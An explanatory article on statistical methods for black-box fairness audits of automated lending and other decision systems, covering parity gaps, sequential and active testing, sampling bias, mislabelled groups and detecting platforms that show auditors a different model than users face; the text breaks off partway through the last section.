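# Black-box fairness audits of machine-learning platforms: methods and the limits set by access

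## What a black-box fairness audit consists of

In a black-box fairness audit, an outside auditor checks whether an automated decision system treats groups of people equally, and can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. Organisations use machine-learning systems to assess loan applications, screen job candidates and moderate social media posts. Auditors hardly ever get access to the algorithm, the implementation or the training data behind these systems, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, so they have to work from the decisions.

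Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications. Some applicants suspect that the model approves women more readily than men, and someone outside the company wants to find out whether they are right.

### The parties and the system

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) names three parties to an audit. The platform is the organisation that runs the decision system, here the lender. The users are the people who depend on its decisions, here the applicants. The auditor checks the system from outside and may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users.

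Several components may turn a completed form into a decision, such as code that cleans up the entries, a statistical model that produces a score, a cut-off, and perhaps a rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. Audit theory treats them all as one function, *h*, that takes an application *x* and returns 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. An auditor who finds a gap therefore cannot tell from the gap alone which component is responsible, but the audit covers everything that affects the decision. If the statistical model is even-handed and the bankruptcy rule is not, the decisions reflect the effect of both.

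*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses the example of a lending company. It defines a black-box query as one in which the auditor sends an applicant's data, *x*, and receives the model's decision, *h*(*x*). The auditor may send queries through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. The auditor does not see the score behind the decision, the applicant's distance from the cut-off, or the reasons for a refusal.

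The audit set is the finite list of inputs that the auditor sends to the platform. How much the auditor can establish with it depends on the audit's goal. Godinot and colleagues distinguish audits that look for a violation from audits that certify its absence. To look for a violation, the auditor can draw inputs at random, compute the measure of interest and fail the platform if it crosses a threshold. To certify that there is no violation, the auditor would strictly have to submit every possible application, and no lender will answer that many. The auditor has to argue instead that the rates on the audit set are close to the rates among all applicants.

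For each application in the set, the auditor also needs to know the protected attribute, the characteristic on which the platform may not discriminate. US credit law covers race, colour, sex, age and national origin, among others, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A platform can act on such an attribute without recording it. First names reveal most people's sex, for example, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the idea that a model is fair merely because it ignores the protected attribute, since other features often predict it. Auditors therefore compare decisions across groups rather than relying on whether the application form asks for sex.

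### Computing the gap

Most audit theory uses the demographic parity gap: the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. With *A* for the protected attribute, coded 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the definition is

μ(*h*) = P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = 0)

μ is the probability that the system approves a random applicant from group 1, minus that probability for group 0. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call a model fair when μ is exactly zero, and the fair set is the set of all such models. The auditor cannot observe these probabilities and instead estimates μ from the approval rates on the audit set, with some sampling error.

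Suppose the auditor sends the lender twenty applications, ten from women and ten from men. The figures below are invented. The auditor sees the approvals, but a black-box audit does not supply the repayment facts in the last two columns.

| Group | Applications | Approved | Would repay | Would repay and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (*A* = 1) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Men (*A* = 0) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

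The approval rates are 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, so the estimated gap is 0.2, or 20 percentage points in favour of women. If the auditor had coded men as group 1, the gap would be −0.2. An auditor who cares only about the size of the gap can drop the sign.

In US employment, federal enforcement agencies compare the same kind of rates by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, so an employer with these figures would fall below the threshold.

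A small parity gap does not guarantee that a lender passes the four-fifths rule unless the gap is zero, although Yan and Zhang suggest that a small gap amounts to a stronger version of the rule. A lender that approves 2% of women and 1% of men has a gap of one percentage point, but it fails the rule because the ratio is 0.5. One that approves 90% of women and 75% of men has a gap of 15 points but passes with a ratio of 0.83. The result of an audit can therefore depend on whether the auditor uses the difference or the ratio, so it is better to choose between them before sending any queries.

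The legal consequences of either kind of gap are currently unsettled in the United States. The four-fifths rule is part of the 1978 guidelines on employee selection. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, and the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations effective July 31, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* recounts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, is moving to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the Commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White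 House for review.

Credit law has moved the same way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has ended federal oversight of "disparate impact" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to American Banker. Disparate impact is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. On the Bureau's reading, the lender's 20-point gap would not by itself breach that Act. Lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the Bureau's rule in federal court on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

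### What parity leaves out

Even where the law does attach weight to the gap, it is a crude measure of fairness. Hardt and colleagues propose a rival, equal opportunity, which looks only at the applicants who would repay and requires that the same share of them get a loan in each group. In the table, 6 of the 8 women who would repay got one, and so did 3 of the 4 men. Both shares are 75%. The lender with a 20-point parity gap meets equal opportunity exactly. (It fails their stricter criterion, equalized odds, which also requires equal approval rates among those who would default. There the lender approved none of 2 women and 1 of 6 men.)

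Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, which the same twenty applicants illustrate. First, parity rules out a lender that makes no mistakes. Such a lender would approve only the 8 women and 4 men who would repay, and its parity gap would be 40 points. Second, parity allows a lender to approve 6 of the women who would repay and the 6 men who would not. Its gap would be zero and its ratio one, but no creditworthy man would get a loan.

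*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already described such a pattern, called a self-fulfilling prophecy. An institution picks unqualified members of a group and later cites their failures as a reason to turn the group away. Parity can also go wrong without malice. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance. An employer who recruits only from economics can take equal shares of both communities and still miss the best people in the first. Parity between two groups also doesn't guarantee parity between their subgroups. Older men might do far worse with the lender than older women while younger men make up the difference.

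Even so, repayment is not a neutral yardstick. Dwork and colleagues also record an argument behind affirmative action, that measures of merit may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On that view, equal opportunity can carry an older unfairness forward, because it takes the recorded outcome as the truth about a person. Neither a parity gap of zero nor one of 20 points shows whether the lender is just, because the gap only describes who gets loans, and judging the lender also requires an argument about who ought to get them.

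Audit theory still mostly uses demographic parity, mainly for a practical reason. Godinot and colleagues choose it because it needs no ground-truth labels, which record what the right decision would have been. Such labels are especially hard to get in lending, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan and an approved one may take years to do so. Parity needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. It is also the standard example in the literature, and Godinot and colleagues note that their results extend readily to other measures that compare the approval rates of two sets of people, including sets defined partly by the true outcome.

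Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that parity is the easiest fairness measure for a platform to manipulate, because it depends only on the decisions and not on how accurate they are for each group. This makes parity a demanding test case for a theory of audits in which the platform may be dishonest.

### The served model and the shown model

The calculation from the table used the answers the auditor received, but black-box access does not guarantee that applicants' answers come from the same function. The served model makes the decisions users get, and the shown model produces the answers the auditor gets. Here, a platform is honest when the two models are the same, regardless of its motives. A lender that answers auditors from a test server running last month's version is therefore not honest, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone. Regulators worry about fairwashing, in which a platform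 appears fair to the auditor while treating its users unfairly.

Suppose the lender's shown model approves 6 of the 10 women and 6 of the 10 men, while its served model approves 6 women and 4 men. The auditor computes a gap of zero, but applicants face a gap of 20 percentage points. Sending the shown model ten thousand more applications would not help, because the auditor would only be measuring the wrong model more precisely.

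Platforms have the opportunity to show auditors something different from what users get. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulatory practice requires auditors to notify a platform before an audit. They also cite two episodes at Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data that the company had supplied through the Social Science One research programme. In the other, a joint study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. These episodes show that what outsiders examine can differ from what users get, although neither was a fairness audit of yes-or-no decisions and neither proves an attempt to deceive.

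### Three questions for the evidence

An auditor who wants to tell the public that the lender treats men and women alike therefore has to determine whether the model they were shown is fair, whether users face that same model, and whether it will stay the same.

Fairness is the only question the auditor can address using the model's answers. With enough answers and each applicant's group, the auditor can estimate the gap between groups for the model the platform shows them. The precision of that estimate is limited by the number of queries they can make.

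A platform is honest if its users face the same model as the auditor. To check this, the auditor needs information beyond the platform's answers to the audit. This can be a prior, which is the auditor's expectation of how any plausible model for the task would answer, or a trusted source, which is a record of the platform's decisions that the platform cannot alter for the auditor. For example, if forty loan applicants have kept their decision letters, and the audit interface gives different answers to the same forms, the auditor has grounds to doubt the lender, whatever its parity gap. An honest lender can still fail the parity test if it approves 60% of women and 40% of men and shows the auditor exactly that.

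One weakness of the letters is that the lender may have updated its model since sending them. An audit describes the system at one time. Yan and Zhang point out that nothing stops a company from switching to a new model after the audit, as long as the new model agrees with the old one on the auditor's queries. Sending the same queries again would not expose the switch. To draw conclusions about next month's applicants, the auditor needs either a limit on which models the lender could switch to or a way to keep checking. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider one-time audits inherently limited for this reason and call for continuous or adaptive ones.

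Theorists have tended to study separately whether a platform answers an audit honestly and whether it keeps the same model afterwards. Yan and Zhang, and later Godinot and colleagues, assume that the platform's answers during the audit are the real outputs of the model in use, and study what the platform could change afterwards. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues drop that assumption and try to detect dishonest answers during the audit, but leave later changes to future work. A guarantee against later changes therefore does not protect applicants who were judged by a different model from the one shown to the auditor.

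## Estimating a fairness gap from the platform's answers

Suppose for now that the lender is honest, so the model it shows the auditor is the one it uses on applicants. The auditor can still only estimate the fairness gap among all applicants from a sample.

### Sampling error

From *n*₁ women's and *n*₀ men's applications, drawn at random, the auditor gets the approval rates p̂₁ and p̂₀. The estimated gap is

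μ̂ = p̂₁ − p̂₀

Another auditor with a different random draw would get a somewhat different number. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

SE = √[ p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/*n*₁ + p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/*n*₀ ]

When each group has at least a few dozen applications, the true gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate in about 95% of audits, so 1.96 standard errors is called the 95% margin.

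The audit of ten women and ten men found approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.22 and a margin of error of 0.43, so the true gap could plausibly lie between −0.23 and 0.63. Twenty applications are therefore too few to establish which group the lender favours. The formula is also rough for samples this small.

With 400 queries split equally between the two groups and approval rates near one half, the standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05 and the margin is about 0.10. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the auditor needs about 4,800 queries per group, or 9,600 in all, to bring it down to 0.02.

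The margin of 0.10 assumes an equal split between men and women. If men make up a tenth of applicants and the auditor draws 400 applications without regard to sex, about 40 will come from men, and the margin grows to 0.16. It is therefore better to draw separately from each group.

The margin of error is largest when approval rates are near one half. At rates of 2% and 1%, 200 queries per group give a margin of about 0.024, but the gap is only 0.01. The auditor would expect to see four approvals in one group and two in the other, which is far too few to apply the four-fifths rule.

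### Testing against a tolerance

Hardly any real system has a gap of exactly zero, so a regulator is more likely to ask whether the gap exceeds some tolerance δ. The auditor then has to choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: |μ| ≤ δ (the lender complies)

H₁: |μ| > δ (the lender violates the tolerance)

The auditor can wrongly fail a compliant lender or wrongly clear a violating one, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of audit. Violation certification limits false accusations and suits formal proceedings. Sensitivity screening tries to miss as few violations as possible.

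If the audit of 400 applications uses a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor can fail the lender only when the observed gap is at least 1.645 standard errors above the tolerance, or about 0.13. This rule keeps the chance of a false accusation to 5%. By the same rule, the auditor could clear the lender only if the observed gap were at least 0.08 below the tolerance. That is impossible with a tolerance of 0.05, so 400 applications are too few to clear any lender. Even if the observed gap were zero, the auditor would need at least 540 applications from each group to clear the lender.

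### Stopping early

The 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor hoping to send 500 queries instead of 9,600 might recompute the interval after every answer and stop the first time it excludes zero, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps checking this way is certain to reject a perfectly fair system eventually.

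Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds one around an imaginary sceptic who bets that the lender is unfair. The sceptic starts with $1 and, in each round, submits one application from a woman and one from a man. If the lender approves only the woman, the sceptic's wealth grows by a fraction λ. If the lender approves only the man, it shrinks by the same fraction, and if the lender treats both alike, it stays the same.

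When the two approval rates are equal, the sceptic is as likely to win as to lose, so they can't expect a profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that their wealth ever reaches $20 to 5%. The auditor can therefore fail the lender at $20 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, no matter how often they look or when they stop. Against a lender that approves 60% of women and 40% of men, a sceptic who stakes 40% of their wealth on each pair (λ = 0.4) would reach $20 after about 80 pairs on average. A real auditor doesn't know the gap beforehand, so they reset λ before each pair using the earlier results.

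In its basic form, this test will eventually fail any lender whose gap is not exactly zero, although Chugg and colleagues also give a version that allows a gap within a set tolerance. The test cannot show that a lender is fair, because wealth may also stay near $1 when the audit has been too short to detect a gap.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a test that can end either way. After each answer, the auditor considers every possible pair of true approval rates and works out how probable each pair makes the approvals observed so far. That probability is the pair's likelihood, *L*. The auditor then compares the best explanation that involves a violation with the best one that does not:

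Λ = max log *L* (over pairs of rates more than δ apart) − max log *L* (over pairs at most δ apart)

The auditor fails the platform if Λ reaches 2.77, passes it if Λ falls to −1.56, and otherwise sends another query. If the budget runs out first, the audit is inconclusive. To fail the platform, the best violating explanation must make the answers 16 times as probable as the best compliant one does. Passing it requires a ratio of just under 5 in the other direction. Failing requires stronger evidence because the target error rates are 5% for wrongly failing a platform and 20% for wrongly passing one.

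Suppose the lender approves 60% of women and 40% of men throughout the audit, and the tolerance is 0.05. After 100 applications from each group, Λ is about 2.3 and the audit continues. After about 122 from each group, Λ crosses 2.77 and the lender fails. If the lender instead approves exactly half of each group, Λ falls slowly, and the auditor needs about 620 applications from each group to pass the lender.

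The two error rates are only targets, because the classical formulas for the stopping values apply when each hypothesis specifies a single value, and here each covers a range of gaps. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore report how often the test was right in simulated audits.

### How many queries the test needed

The simulations used two sets of US census data, the American Community Survey (ACS) for California in 2018 and an older benchmark called Adult. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained neural networks on each to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. They set the tolerance at 0.05 and the budget at 4,000 queries, and ran each audit 20 times. The table gives the average number of queries before the audit ended, including audits that ended without a conclusion.

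| Data and network | Criterion | True gap | Decisions only | With scores | With logits | Inconclusive, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, larger | Parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 25% |
| ACS, smaller | Parity | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 | 30% |
| Adult, larger | Parity | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 | 0% |
| Adult, smaller | Parity | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 | 0% |
| ACS, larger | Equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 | 30% |
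| ACS, smaller | Equal opportunity | 0.009 | 1,257 | 550 | 2,829 | 0% |
| Adult, larger | Equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 | 80% |
| Adult, smaller | Equal opportunity | 0.082 | 2,492 | 3,045 | 2,717 | 70% |

The number of decisions an audit needs depends largely on how far the true gap is from the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.17, about 200 decisions were enough to settle every audit. With a gap of 0.09, the average rose to about 2,400, and at least a quarter of the audits used up their budget without reaching an answer. This is a problem for regulation, since a platform that tunes its model so that the gap is just above the tolerance will usually get an inconclusive audit rather than a failed one.

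An inconclusive verdict is better than a wrong one, and the test reached the wrong verdict in only two of the 160 audits that used decisions alone. Both times, it failed a compliant network on equal opportunity. A conventional test that always spent the full budget was right in 95% to 100% of audits. The comparison somewhat favors the conventional test in the Adult equal-opportunity audits, where the full budget covered all 3,362 people in the pool. Pitsiorlas and colleagues define the true gap over that pool, so the conventional test could not miss it.

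For equal opportunity, the auditor can use only the people who actually earn more than $50,000. Pitsiorlas and colleagues attribute the extra queries to this smaller pool. The table doesn't isolate that effect, because the two networks that violated equal opportunity on Adult also had equal-opportunity gaps much closer to the tolerance than their parity gaps were. A parity gap of 0.08 would also have taken many queries to detect.

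### What scores and logits add

Some platforms return a score or a logit rather than just a yes or no. A score is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the right answer is yes, and a logit is the same estimate before the model converts it to that range. Access to logits is sometimes called white-box access, although the auditor still sees none of the model's internals. With either scores or logits, the auditor can compare the two groups' average values instead of their approval rates.

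Logits shortened parity audits by a factor of about three on ACS and between two and three on Adult. Scores shortened them on Adult but hardly at all on ACS. For equal opportunity, scores more than halved the length of the audits needed to pass the two compliant networks on ACS, but logits made those audits longer and usually inconclusive. Neither helped consistently on Adult.

These savings come from measuring the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions. Suppose the lender gives every woman a score of 0.55, and gives half the men 0.9 and the other half 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender approves all the women and half the men, a parity gap of 50 percentage points. The auditor must also pick a separate tolerance for scores or logits, because 0.05 on one scale has no fixed equivalent on another. The number of queries depends partly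 on that choice. It seems safest to use scores to decide where to look and to base the verdict on decisions.

### Choosing which queries to send

Random draws waste queries on applications whose outcome the auditor could have predicted. An auditor who has seen the lender refuse fifty applicants with recent bankruptcies learns little from a fifty-first. Active auditing uses the answers so far to choose the next query. Yan and Zhang proposed this for parity, and Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which introduced the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA).

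BAFA relies on surrogates, which are small models that the auditor trains to imitate the platform's. It begins with a small sample that covers each group and repeats these steps:

1. Among surrogates that reproduce the platform's scores so far to within a small error, find the one with the largest fairness gap and the one with the smallest.
2. Treat the two gaps as the ends of an interval for the platform's own gap, and stop if the interval is narrow enough.
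3. Otherwise, query the 16 inputs on which the two surrogates disagree most, and return to the first step.

Each new batch of answers rules out some surrogates, so the interval should narrow. The midpoint is the estimate.

Hartmann and colleagues audited models that rank inputs by score, and measured how well each model ranks inputs within each group. For a model that detects toxic comments, this measure, called the AUC, is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The fairness gap here is the difference between two groups' AUCs, not demographic parity. Computing this gap requires the true label of every input as well as its group.

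The first test used a toxicity classifier that the researchers had biased to produce an AUC gap of about 0.14. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to reduce its error to 0.02, while stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group, needed 5,956. Much of the reduction came from the surrogates rather than the choice of queries, since randomly drawn queries with the same surrogates needed 457. Picking informative queries without surrogate bounds can take more queries than stratified sampling. A method that favoured inputs with scores near one half needed 8,436.

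The second test used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model from 2025, to identify professors from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The true gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 is at least about half the gap. The results Hartmann and colleagues also report for an error of 0.05 mean very little in this case, because an auditor who sent no queries and guessed a gap of zero would have been within that error.

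These counts mark the point at which the average error fell below the target, which the researchers could calculate because they knew the true gap. An auditor in practice doesn't know it and has to rely on the interval. On the toxicity classifier, whose architecture resembled the surrogates', the interval contained the true gap in at least 95% of rounds. On GPT-4.1-mini it did so in only 33% to 37%. The interval missed by only about 0.01 on average, but an auditor could not present it as a 95% guarantee. BAFA also needs more computation in exchange for fewer queries. The 196 runs took 828 hours on graphics processors, or about four hours each. This is worthwhile when a platform strictly limits queries, but not when each query costs a fraction of a cent.

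An auditor who picks difficult cases also has to give up the simple estimator, because approval rates among those cases may not match the rates among all applicants. Zhou and colleagues conclude that freely chosen cases cannot measure a system's average performance but can test whether some sizeable subgroup gets results below a set standard. A betting test like the sceptic's sometimes settled that question with as few as 20 cases. Finding such a subgroup proves that the problem exists, but failing to find one proves little unless the auditor's search would have uncovered an existing problem.

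### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, the usual measure is the largest gap between any two of them. The auditor needs a separate sample from each group, so estimating the gap for every pair among four groups with a margin of 0.02 takes about 19,200 queries. The risk of false alarms grows faster than the number of queries. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and an auditor who tests each pair at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms from a lender that treats all ten groups alike. Tang and colleagues combine their certification test with a method that limits the rate of false flags across subgroups.

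In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) change the query so that the auditor submits one person from each group together and receives only comparisons of the model's decisions. For a woman and a man, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the woman, −1 if it approves only the man, and 0 if it approves both or neither.

The average of these answers is the parity gap, however the auditor pairs the women and men. In the original audit of ten women and ten men, the answers add up to 2 under any pairing, so their average is 2/10, which is the gap of 0.2.

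The *k*-ALeBi algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules for predicting the comparisons. It draws sets of people at random, submits a set only if the remaining candidates disagree about the answer, and removes every candidate that got it wrong. It then estimates the gaps from a surviving rule. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to (*d* + log(4/*p*))/ε, where *d* measures how rich the list of candidates is, *p* is the permitted chance of failure, and ε is the share of comparisons the final rule may get wrong. With random sampling, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error in the gap, so active selection needs fewer queries when the auditor wants high precision. The guarantee holds only if the list contains a rule that matches the platform's model. An auditor who considers only simple rules when the lender uses a complicated one may remove every candidate.

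Ajarra and Basu tested the method on records of criminal defendants (two groups), German loan applicants (four groups) and students. After 1,000 queries, it generally came closer to the true gap than direct sampling did. A rival method that tried to reconstruct the whole model sometimes did even better, with almost no error, when its list of candidates included the right model. In a comparison with Yan and Zhang's algorithm on the defendants' records, the errors were 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference too small to matter to a regulator. The query counts also make the method look slightly more efficient than it is, because a query about four groups uses four people's applications.

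The main advantage of comparisons is that they reveal less about the model than individual decisions do. Individual decisions help an outsider copy the model, so a platform that fears copying may restrict audits. However, an ordinary loan form returns decisions, so the platform would have to build a service that returns comparisons.

### When the sample differs from the users

All of these methods assume that the auditor's applications resemble those the platform receives. If they don't, sending more of them will not correct the resulting error in the estimate.

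*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite et al., 2025) shows how large the error can be. Suppose the lender approves all the women and none of the men who have a foreign address, and treats all other men and women alike. None of its real applicants has a foreign address, so the true gap is zero. If a tenth of the auditor's applications have one, the auditor will measure a gap of 0.10. In general, if the real applicants and the auditor's sample differ by α (the largest difference in how common any type of applicant is), the error can be as large as α. The auditor can also measure too small a gap, when the unfair rule applies to real applicants whom the sample leaves out.

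A demonstration with census data suggests that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. The researchers trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its parity gap between the sexes in California was 0.01. They then audited the same model using people from each of the other states in the data, and the estimates differed from the Californian gap by 0.13 on average. With data from Nebraska, Utah or four other states, the auditor would have put the gap above 0.2 and failed the model. These estimates were calculated correctly, and people in Utah would face a large gap if someone used the Californian model on them. The parity gap depends on both the model and the population, so a lender's model has no single gap that an auditor could measure on just any set of applicants.

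An auditor who knew the make-up of the lender's applicants could weight the sample to match, but platforms usually keep that information private. *P2NIA* proposes that the platform supply the data instead. The auditor specifies the protected attribute and the number of records needed. The platform runs its model on its own users' records, disguises the results to protect privacy, and releases them. The auditor then computes the gap without sending any queries.

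The platform can disguise the records by changing entries at random with a known probability, or by generating artificial records that preserve the relationships between group, true outcome and decision. Both methods satisfy differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can affect what the platform releases. With a weak privacy setting, the auditor's estimates came close to the true gap even from modest samples, but stronger privacy made them less accurate.

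Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compared this with a black-box audit that settled on the wrong value however many queries it used. That audit was a weak baseline, though, because it made up applicants by drawing every attribute uniformly from its possible values, so that a 20-year-old widow was as likely as a 45-year-old husband. An auditor with census data for the right region would do better. The remedy also depends heavily on the platform being honest, because the platform now chooses the records as well as the answers.

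### When the auditor guesses the protected attribute

Real application records often omit the protected attribute, and the auditor may have to infer it, for instance by guessing sex from first names. Wrong guesses mix the two groups together. Suppose there are as many women as men, the auditor mislabels a fraction *e* of each, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the lender's decisions. The people labelled as women then include a share *e* of men, and the reverse holds for those labelled as men. The measured approval rates are

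women: (1 − *e*)*p*₁ + *e* *p*₀

men: (1 − *e*)*p*₀ + *e* *p*₁

The difference between the two measured rates is (1 − 2*e*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀), which is the true gap shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.16. With 25% wrong, it is measured as 0.10, and if the auditor guesses the labels by tossing a coin, the measured gap is zero. Sending more queries makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the shrinkage.

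If the auditor knows *e*, they can divide the measured gap by 1 − 2*e*. The same kind of correction works on records that a platform has randomly altered for privacy, because the platform discloses the probability of a change. The correction enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate, so the auditor needs more queries. Keeping the margin at 0.02 takes about 4,800 queries per group when every label is correct, 7,500 when a tenth are wrong, and 19,200 when a quarter are wrong.

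When one group is small, the formula for equal groups underestimates how much mislabelling shrinks the measured gap. If women are a tenth of applicants and the auditor mislabels 10% of each sex, half the people labelled as women are men. The measured gap is then about 49% of the true one, not the 80% the formula gives.

Mistakes that are related to the decisions are worse, because they can reverse the result. In the example of ten women, six of them approved, and ten men, four of them approved, the auditor might mislabel two of the approved women as men and two of the refused men as women. The group labelled as women would then have four approvals out of ten, and the group labelled as men would have six. The auditor would report a gap of 20 points in favour of men, when the lender favours women by 20 points. Something like this could happen if the auditor guesses sex from occupation and the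 lender also takes occupation into account. The auditor could not detect the problem from the sample size or the margin. Detecting it requires a subsample of people whose sex is on record, to check whether the mislabelled ones get loans at the same rate as others of the same sex.

An auditor who invents the applications doesn't have to guess whether each applicant is a woman or a man. But the auditor must also invent incomes, debts and job histories that match those of the lender's real applicants.

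## Testing fairness and honesty separately

All the estimates so far describe the model that the platform shows the auditor, which may not be the one that applicants face. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore use the platform's answers twice, first to measure fairness and then to judge whether an honest platform could plausibly have given those answers.

In a plain-language summary of the work, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel emissions scandal, in which a car's computer detected the test bench and cut the engine's power to pass. The test-bench reading alone doesn't show an inspector how the car runs on the road, but an inspector who also knows roughly what such an engine must emit can notice when the reading is implausibly low.

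### Two tests on the same answers

In this framework, the auditor sends the lender the whole audit set at once, the lender returns its answers, and the auditor runs both tests on them. The lender can tell that the queries come from an auditor, and it sees every query before answering any. This is harder for the auditor than sending forms one at a time through the public website. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues chose this setting as a worst case. Sending everything at once also rules out active methods such as BAFA.

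The second test judges plausibility against the auditor's prior, *H*, which is the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect given what they know about the task. For loans, *H* might leave out a model that refuses everyone, or one that approves people with no income and refuses people with high incomes and clean records. The fair set, *F*, depends only on the fairness criterion, so a model can belong to both sets, only one, or neither.

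Write *h*ᵤ for the served model and *h*ₐ for the shown model. The two tests are

fairness: is *h*ₐ in *F*?

honesty: is *h*ₐ in *H*?

A platform is honest when *h*ₐ = *h*ᵤ, but the auditor can't check this without seeing the served model. The honesty test therefore checks only whether the platform's answers are plausible, meaning that they lie in *H*. If the prior is right, an honest platform's answers always lie in *H*, so answers outside *H* prove that the platform is dishonest. Answers inside *H* don't prove that it is honest, because *H* usually contains many models and the platform serves only one of them.

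The auditor sees only the answers to the audit set, so in practice both tests apply to patterns of answers. Godinot's doctoral thesis *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, which restates the framework, treats a model as its list of answers to the auditor's cases. If ten women and ten men apply, there are 1,048,576 ways to approve or refuse the twenty applications. *F* consists of the 184,756 patterns that give women and men equal approval rates. If the auditor allows a tolerance, *F* also includes patterns in which the rates are nearly equal.

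### The four possible results

| | Plausible (in *H*) | Implausible (outside *H*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair (in *F*)** | The platform passes both tests. It may be honest and fair, or it may have shown a plausible fair model in place of the one it serves. | The platform is dishonest. The gap that users face is unknown. |
| **Unfair (outside *F*)** | The platform fails on fairness. It is probably honest, though the test can't confirm that. | The platform is dishonest, or the prior is wrong. |

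The framework is mainly meant to catch answers that are fair but implausible. An auditor who finds such answers has established only that users face a different model. That model could also be fair, for example if the lender answered from a badly maintained test server. Godinot argues that unfairness is more likely, because a platform serving a fair model has no incentive to show the auditor a different one. This argument rests on the platform's motives, and the answers alone can't confirm it.

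A result outside both sets is odd, because a lender trying to deceive the auditor would be unlikely to choose answers that also fail the fairness test. Before accusing the lender, it makes sense to check for a broken interface or a prior that doesn't suit this lender.

Godinot's version of the procedure merges the two tests into one verdict. The platform passes only if it gets few enough of the auditor's cases wrong and its gap is below a tolerance. A single verdict is simple, but a regulator who reads "fail" can't tell whether the lender discriminated or gave false answers. As written, the procedure also compares the signed gap with the tolerance, so a large gap in favour of the other group would pass unless the auditor takes the absolute value first.

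*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) separates the verdicts "unfair" and "manipulative" because the law should respond differently to discrimination and to hiding it. It lists platforms that are fair and honest, fair but dishonest, or unfair and dishonest. It omits platforms that are honest but unfair, which need to change their models. A lender that gave implausible answers first needs to supply its model's real answers, because the regulator doesn't yet know what the model does.

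### Two assumptions that keep the audit from being pointless

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues make two assumptions:

*h*ᵤ ∈ *H* (the served model is plausible)

*H* ∩ *F* ≠ ∅ (at least one plausible model is fair)

The first protects honest platforms from false accusations. An honest platform shows the auditor the model it serves, and that model is in *H*, so the platform passes the honesty test.

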